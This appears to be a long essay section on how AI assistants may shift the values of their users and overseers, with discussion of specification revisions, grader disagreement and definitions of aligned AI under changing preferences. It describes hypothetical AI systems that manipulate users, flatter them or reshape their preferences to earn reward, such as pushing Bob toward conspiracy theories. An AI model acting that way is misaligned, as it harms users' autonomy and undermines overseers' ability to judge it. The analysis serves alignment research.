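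The meaning of "manipulation" could shift in the same way. In its October 2025 text, OpenAI promised not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared that text with the October 2026 one and found these promises unchanged. But a reader who has come to enjoy daily compliments may no longer count them as manipulation, and someone who has read a lot about chatbot harms may start to see ordinary politeness as manipulative.

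Nobody appears to have tested whether using an assistant changes how people read its specification. Researchers could ask new users to judge some stored answers against a few of its clauses, and ask them to do it again after six months.

### What graders bring to the text

A model that grades compliance with a specification also has to interpret its wording. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compares three models' verdicts on whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%, and o3 flagged 35.5%. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of the responses, but they would have agreed on about 51% if they had flagged responses at random at those rates. Agreement among all three models was 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect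 agreement.

A developer who replaced o3 with Claude 4 Sonnet as grader would thus have seen compliance fall from 64.5% to 51.9%, even though the responses and the Spec's text were unchanged. The researchers traced most of the disagreements to different interpretations of the Spec's principles, not to carelessness. The responses came from a stress test, so graders would probably agree more often about everyday requests.

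In one of the disputed cases, a user wanted a home-school curriculum that fitted certain religious views, and the graders reached opposite verdicts on the same response because they disagreed about what counts as scientifically factual. The 2024 clause wouldn't have settled this, because graders could still disagree about whether a paragraph on the scientific evidence was information or an attempt to change the parent's mind.

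Human graders don't interpret a specification much more consistently. For *SpecEval* (2025), three people judged each of 60 responses from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models against a statement from the Model Spec. Their agreement looked low after correcting for chance, but this measure tends to be low when nearly all the responses comply. If two people each passed 90% of responses at random, they would agree on 82% of them, which leaves little room to do better than chance. On average, each person agreed with the model judges at least as much as with the other people.

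This supports using models as graders, but it doesn't show that the models read the text as its writers did. The human graders specialise in labelling data for AI developers, so they are probably among the people most exposed to AI output. If exposure changes how people understand "helpful", their reading may have changed already.

Guo and Wolfe added rubrics because the Spec alone, though sufficient in theory, gave less accurate grades. GPT-5 and similar models helped write these rubrics, and researchers reviewed each one and checked it against answers that people had labelled. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, also got the highest score of the six models tested. It may have been the most compliant, but a model that misreads a clause when answering could misread it the same way when grading. The rubrics reduce this risk most where compliance is easy to see, such as when the grader only has to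 count haikus. A rubric on flattery needs further words, which readers may understand differently.

### When the people who have moved hold the pen

OpenAI has revised the Spec at least six times since the first draft. Any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The company usually aims to describe behaviour no more than about three months ahead of its current models. When training accidentally teaches a model something that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI treats it as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec is sensible if the conflict has exposed a bad rule. But staff who have grown used to the behaviour may decide that a rule is bad when it is only inconvenient.

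Anthropic also replaced its first constitution, published in May 2023, with a new one in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) explains that this was partly because Claude had struggled to apply the old instructions to new situations. While writing the new one, Anthropic consulted outside experts and asked earlier Claude models for input, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*. The AI can therefore influence its written standard directly, as well as through the people who write it.

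OpenAI has substantially revised its approach to changing people's minds since 2024. In the February 2025 revision of its Model Spec, it described refusing to discuss a topic as itself a form of agenda, a change that Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* calls a major shift. On 27 October 2025, it added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties", which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

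OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the spec around five values on 29 October 2026. One is human agency, meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The model may now point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat its guess about what she would decide on reflection as her decision. It should take a side only if the user explicitly asks, not because it thinks she wants to hear its opinion.

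A strict reader of the 2024 clause might have objected to the remark about the email, but it's hard to see these revisions as the Spec becoming more tolerant. The section on real-world ties made it stricter about attachment, and the 2026 text warns against optimising for immediate approval. The change to style guidance fits the worry about co-drift better. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance and wants style to adapt to what people prefer. That may well produce better writing, but if users' taste in warmth or bluntness drifts, the Spec now gives people less to measure the drift against.

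### Ways to hold a text steady

The simplest remedy is to keep every dated version. OpenAI set up a public repository for its Model Spec and said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it planned to publish new versions there. Mowshowitz compared versions and noticed that the rule on controlling side effects had dropped from root level to user level, which means users can override it. Old versions are also useful for grading. The compliance rates below are invented.

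| | Graded by January text | Graded by December text |
|---|---|---|
| January assistant | 80% | 70% |
| December assistant | 70% | 85% |

A developer who grades each assistant against the specification in force at the time will report that compliance rose from 80% to 85%, even though compliance with the January specification fell by 10 points. Anyone who kept the January specification can detect this fall, as long as the grader still interprets it as people did in January.

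Worked cases with fixed verdicts can help preserve that reading. OpenAI compares the Spec to a written constitution, which needs rulings on particular cases to clarify its meaning. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The example includes an answer that provides the plan, marked as compliant, and one that first demands an ethical justification, marked as non-compliant. A developer could hide such verdicts, have current staff or a new grading model judge the cases, and compare their judgments with the originals, much as it would with stored labels.

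Easy cases help little with this, because someone whose standard has drifted will still get them right. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 Spec have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The imaginary team would do better to store its reply about the second shop, with a note that the reply counts as informing someone and not as pressure.

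Developers should also record the reason for each change. OpenAI explains one change by saying that earlier models needed an instruction to show their work before answering hard calculations, while newer ones learn this in training. Anyone can check that reason by testing a model. "Users prefer it" is a poorer reason, because users' preferences may themselves have drifted. The label on a change can also mislead. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI cut back its sections on loving humanity and being curious under the heading of style, because he considers them much more than style.

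The strongest remedy would be to require outside consent before a developer loosens a rule about influence over users. OpenAI has so far only consulted people. About 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules before the February 2025 revision, and OpenAI made some changes as a result. In October 2026 it asked the public where they disagreed with the new text, but it remains free to ignore the answers. If an outside body had a veto, OpenAI would at least have to explain to people who don't work with its models all day why a change is justified, though those people may well use the models. A panel with little exposure to AI would be better placed to object, but it might be hard to assemble.

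### The case against freezing the text

A veto can also block good changes, and a text that nobody may revise keeps its mistakes and omissions. If OpenAI had frozen the Spec in 2024, the Spec would still have no section on real-world ties, and one of its defaults could still discourage models from correcting a user's dangerous belief. If Anthropic had frozen its first constitution, Claude would still lack guidance in situations nobody had foreseen.

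Anthropic argues that good judgment can adapt to new situations in ways that static rules can't, but that it is less predictable and harder to evaluate. Anthropic considers clear rules most useful when errors would be severe, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. Anthropic is discussing Claude's judgment, but the argument applies to overseers too. If their sense of what counts as flattery may be drifting, that is a reason to keep firm rules about flattery, even if the rest of the specification leaves more to judgment.

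A developer can use an old specification as a reference without still following it. It can train and release its models under the latest version and still have them graded once a year against the 2024 version, using the old worked cases to check how the grader interprets that version. If the grades under the two versions diverge, the developer will have to explain which revisions caused the gap and why it made them. Some of those explanations will be good, but the old specification can't be used to determine which ones.

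## When a change in human values is learning and when it is corruption

A baseline can show that people's standards have changed, but not whether they have changed for the worse. Suppose the imaginary team kept everything from January: the assistant's answers, the ratings, a frozen copy of the model and the written rules. These records would show that the six have come to find blunt answers rude. But the records would look the same whether the assistant flattered them into this view, or they were needlessly harsh in January and a year with a more considerate assistant improved their manners.

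### How a well-meaning AI could damage people's values

Some AI safety researchers worry that even an AI that does its best to serve people could damage their values by accident. They compare human values to an image classifier, which may be reliable on photographs like those in its training data but make absurd mistakes on others, especially on adversarial examples, which someone has altered slightly to fool it. Human values may fail in a similar way outside the limited range of situations in which people formed them.

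An AI could take people outside that range by giving them new powers faster than their moral thinking can keep up, or by inventing pleasures they can't resist. If someone asks an AI to help her work out what she truly values, it may search through many arguments and settle on one that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Defending people against manipulation is harder than manipulating them, because anyone can measure whether an argument changed someone's mind, but a defender has to tell manipulation from useful information.

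People have some protection against the corruption of their values. They have used explicit reasoning to cope with environments very unlike those in which humans evolved, and when their reasoning and gut feeling disagree, the confusion is a warning sign. But the two can go wrong together, as when someone reasons her way to what she already wanted to believe.

Some values have a weaker claim on us than others, even though it may seem odd to call a person's values mistaken if they are the standard for what is good for her. If a cosmic ray struck a woman's brain and left her with a passion for cruelty, few people would want an AI to serve that passion just because it was now hers. Most real changes in values are less clearly corruption than this one, but less clearly learning than a change brought about by a good argument.

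Researchers could try to settle such cases by asking what people would have valued without AI. For now, they can at least ask people who have hardly used it. After a generation, schools, jobs, friendships and politics will all have developed alongside AI, and it will be much harder to work out what the same people would have wanted without it. Even a correct answer wouldn't end the argument, because people with different ethical views can disagree about whether the same change is corruption or progress.

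### Whose preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues, who used Bob and Diana to show how training can reward influence, compare eight definitions of an aligned AI that differ in which preferences are used to score what the AI does.

| Definition | Preferences that score the AI's actions |
|---|---|
| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have developed without the AI |
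| Real-time reward | Those she has at each moment |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, counting only the next step |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with |
| Privileged reward | One set that the developer considers correct |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have, each with a veto |

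Scoring an AI by a person's initial preferences protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. It works badly in a cooking game where a robot helps a player who at first enjoys only delivering plates of soup but comes to like whatever task he does. The robot gets the most reward by preventing him from putting onions in a pot, even when adding them would help the team, because he might start to enjoy doing so. The natural shifts definition avoids some of this by allowing for tastes the person would have developed anyway. But it works badly for Derek, the would-be poet. Without the AI, he would never try the life he longs for and would go on wanting it, so the AI is rewarded for pushing him into it.

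**Current preferences.** Real-time scoring does better with Derek, because his misery as a poet would count against making him one. But with the cook, it rewards the opposite manipulation. Each soup takes three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes handling onions gets more enjoyment from every soup. The robot scores best by blocking the plates until he gives up and learns to like onions. The myopic version ignores such future gains and leaves the original Bob alone, but it picks clickbait over news. The constrained version avoids these mistakes by forbidding all influence, which would also rule out a tutor or a therapy chatbot whose purpose is to change people.

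Scoring by final preferences favours real news if the reader has become disillusioned with clickbait, because he will rate clickbait poorly in hindsight. This scoring method is the worst choice for Bob, because the AI can score well just by changing his preferences before he gives his verdict.

A developer could choose one set of a person's preferences and score by it. Choosing the natural Bob's preferences will get Bob's case right, but choosing the ambitious Derek's will make Derek miserable. Some philosophers would use the preferences of an ideal observer who is fully informed, calm and impartial, but nobody can reach that state and report what those preferences are.

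Under ParetoUD, the AI may act only if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Compared with doing nothing, each conspiracy theory would lower the natural Bob's total by 110 points and raise the influenced Bob's by 200. The natural Bob objects, so the AI leaves him alone. But Diana's scores are identical to Bob's, so her tired self can block every nudge to exercise, however glad she would be afterwards.

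Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight definitions either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical, often leaving inaction as the only option. Their examples are very simple, and they accept that readers may disagree about which outcomes are acceptable, so their analysis doesn't prove that no good definition exists.

They also argue more generally that if an AI ought to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, any rule based only on their identical scores will be wrong about one of them. The difference must be something the scores leave out, such as how the change came about. For the same reason, even perfect ratings from January and December couldn't show which month's team had the better standard.

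The difficulty is older than AI. Derek's story comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit considered whether someone could evaluate her life as a whole without favouring any moment in it, and concluded that this was impossible in practice because every evaluation happens at a particular time. A later philosopher, Richard Pettigrew, proposes that people make decisions using a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. But somebody has to choose the weights, and if the team decides in December how much its January views should count, it will use its December values to decide.

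Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, without any theory of how to do it. An AI might likewise make acceptable choices even if nobody can define the best ones.

### The cost of holding people to their past values

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses a mathematical model to argue that holding on to old values has drawbacks, even though it might seem safe when nobody can tell learning from corruption. In the model, the world keeps changing, and so do the values that suit it. At each step, a user moves her values a fraction w of the way towards those that suit current conditions. Her assistant also pulls her a fraction α of the way towards its record of her values, which is always somewhat out of date. The assistant updates that record by moving it a fraction λ of the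 way towards her present values.

If conditions change at a steady speed v, a single user ends up trailing behind them by

v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

At the paper's default settings (w = 0.05, α = λ = 0.1), she trails by 40 steps' worth of change, compared with 20 without the assistant. The assistant's record trails by 50, only 10 more than she does. In the model, people decide how much to use an assistant by how well it matches their own values, so she keeps using one that is holding her back. Like the overseer who adapts quickly to flattery, she can compare the assistant only with herself. If the assistant learned faster, with λ = 0.5, she would trail by only 24 steps.

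The lag can also slow social change if institutions follow people's values. Suppose institutions respond to people as quickly as people respond to conditions, and the other settings stay the same. Society would then change at half the pace set by outside forces such as new technology if nobody had an assistant, and at a third of that pace if everyone did.

These results assume that society is moving in a good direction. The paper acknowledges that its model can't distinguish adaptive change from harmful change, and that old values might protect people if, for example, respect for human rights were eroding. The lag that delays a reform would also delay a slide into cruelty. The paper proposes weakening the assistant's pull when a user's values no longer suit conditions, but someone would have to know which values do suit them. The model therefore shows the harm of anchoring people to the past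 when change is good, which fixed texts also do when they preserve old mistakes.

### Who would set the limits

*Constructive Alignment* proposes governing how preferences develop instead of choosing one moment's preferences to serve. Besides limiting how far an AI may move people from a baseline, it sets four conditions:

- **Inner coherence:** The AI should not set a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and deeper values against one another.
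- **Reflective endorsement:** She should not reject the outcome when she looks back at the end.
- **Epistemic integrity:** The AI should not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** The less certain the AI is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The condition on factual beliefs distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's, which scores alone can't do. Conspiracy theories would make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise need not mislead Diana about anything. The condition is less helpful with a growing taste for warm answers, which may involve no factual error.

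The proposal leaves open how much regret, inner conflict or influence to permit, and these choices can decide the outcome. Its influence budget, for instance, limits the sum of the gaps between the person and the baseline at every step. Suppose someone learns one valuable thing from an AI in her first month, which moves her one unit from the baseline, and she never changes again. Counted monthly, that lesson would use up a budget of 24 in two years. A larger budget would allow the lesson, but it would also allow an equally large and lasting change that harmed her.

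The choice of baseline matters just as much. The proposal suggests that the right baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. It also acknowledges that a no-intervention baseline is a poor guide where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

Each party that could set the limits has a drawback. A developer may profit from influence that keeps customers, and its staff, who use the assistants all day, may be influenced themselves. The user has the best claim to decide about her own values, but she might loosen the limits after the AI has changed her, as Bob surely would. She could require a delay or a trusted friend's agreement before any loosening, though her earlier decision would then restrict her later choices. A regulator could resist commercial pressure, but it would be deciding how far citizens may change their minds.

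### An overseer who approves of her own change

Suppose one of the six says in December that she used to be too harsh, that the assistant taught her to value gentle criticism, and that she is glad it did. She means it, and the records prove that the assistant caused the change. There are several ways to test whether the change was legitimate.

**Informed consent beforehand.** She agreed to use a writing assistant, but nobody told her that it would change her taste, because nobody knew. This counts against the change, though not decisively, since people rarely consent in advance to how a friend or a novel will change them. Asking her to consent to each of twelve monthly updates wouldn't solve the problem, because the assistant would already have begun to change her before most of them.

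**Endorsement afterwards.** L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein propose that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off by her own later judgment. The overseer passes this test, but so does the influenced Bob. Alice, another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, also passes. She asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her later satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied. The reflective endorsement condition has the same weakness, because it relies on the person's final preferences.

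Regret is more informative than approval, and much more informative than a lack of regret. Some users in the study by Sharma and colleagues sent messages that Claude had drafted and later said things like "it wasn't me", which is good evidence that something had gone wrong.

Pettigrew suggests a stricter test, that the person should approve of the change both before and after it. This protects the original Bob, but some of the best changes people undergo would also fail the test. A bigot, for example, might have hated the idea of losing his prejudice. To apply the test to the overseer, someone would have had to ask her in January what she thought of becoming gentler.

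**Openness to reasons.** Sharma and colleagues imagine someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She recognises the forest's ecological importance, but while talking to an AI she unknowingly comes under pressure to put economic needs first. They would call her new judgment inauthentic. She might have reached the same view by weighing good arguments, so the view alone doesn't show whether anything went wrong.

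The overseer's colleagues could therefore ask what would change her mind. Suppose they find that people fix flaws in their business plans less often after gentle criticism than after blunt criticism. If she reconsiders, her standard still responds to something other than the assistant. There is more reason to worry if she dismisses the finding because blunt answers are unpleasant. This is the most useful of the tests, but the evidence needs to come from outside the assistant. The ideal reasoner in Chandra and colleagues' simulation was also open to reasons, but it spiralled because those reasons came from a flattering chatbot. If the change is only a matter of taste, there may be no outside evidence to offer.

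Reversibility is a poor test of whether a change is legitimate. She could go back to the January version for a month, and if she came to like it again, her new taste probably depended on continued use. If she didn't, that wouldn't show that the change was bad, because learning can be very hard to reverse. People who can read, for example, struggle to look at a word without reading it. A temporary change can also do lasting damage if she approves a bad release in the meantime. But reversibility limits the harm from misjudging a change. While the team is unsure, it can keep the January version running and postpone decisions that it couldn't undo.
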